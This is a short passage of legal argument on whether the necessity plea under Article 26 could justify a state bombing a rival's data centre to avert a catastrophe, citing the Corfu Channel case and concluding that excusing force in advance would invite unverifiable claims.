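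The hardest objection is that bombing might be the only way to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the evidence was overwhelming, the Security Council had deadlocked, no cyber operation could reach the computers, and only a strike on the building would save everyone. On the majority view of Article 26, the plea would still fail. The government would probably attack anyway and claim self-defence. Other governments could then decline to punish it, or a court could do little more than declare the strike unlawful, as the ICJ did over Britain's minesweeping at Corfu. If the law instead excused force in such cases in advance, every government that attacked a rival's data centre would claim the excuse, and nobody could check the claim once the data centre had been destroyed.
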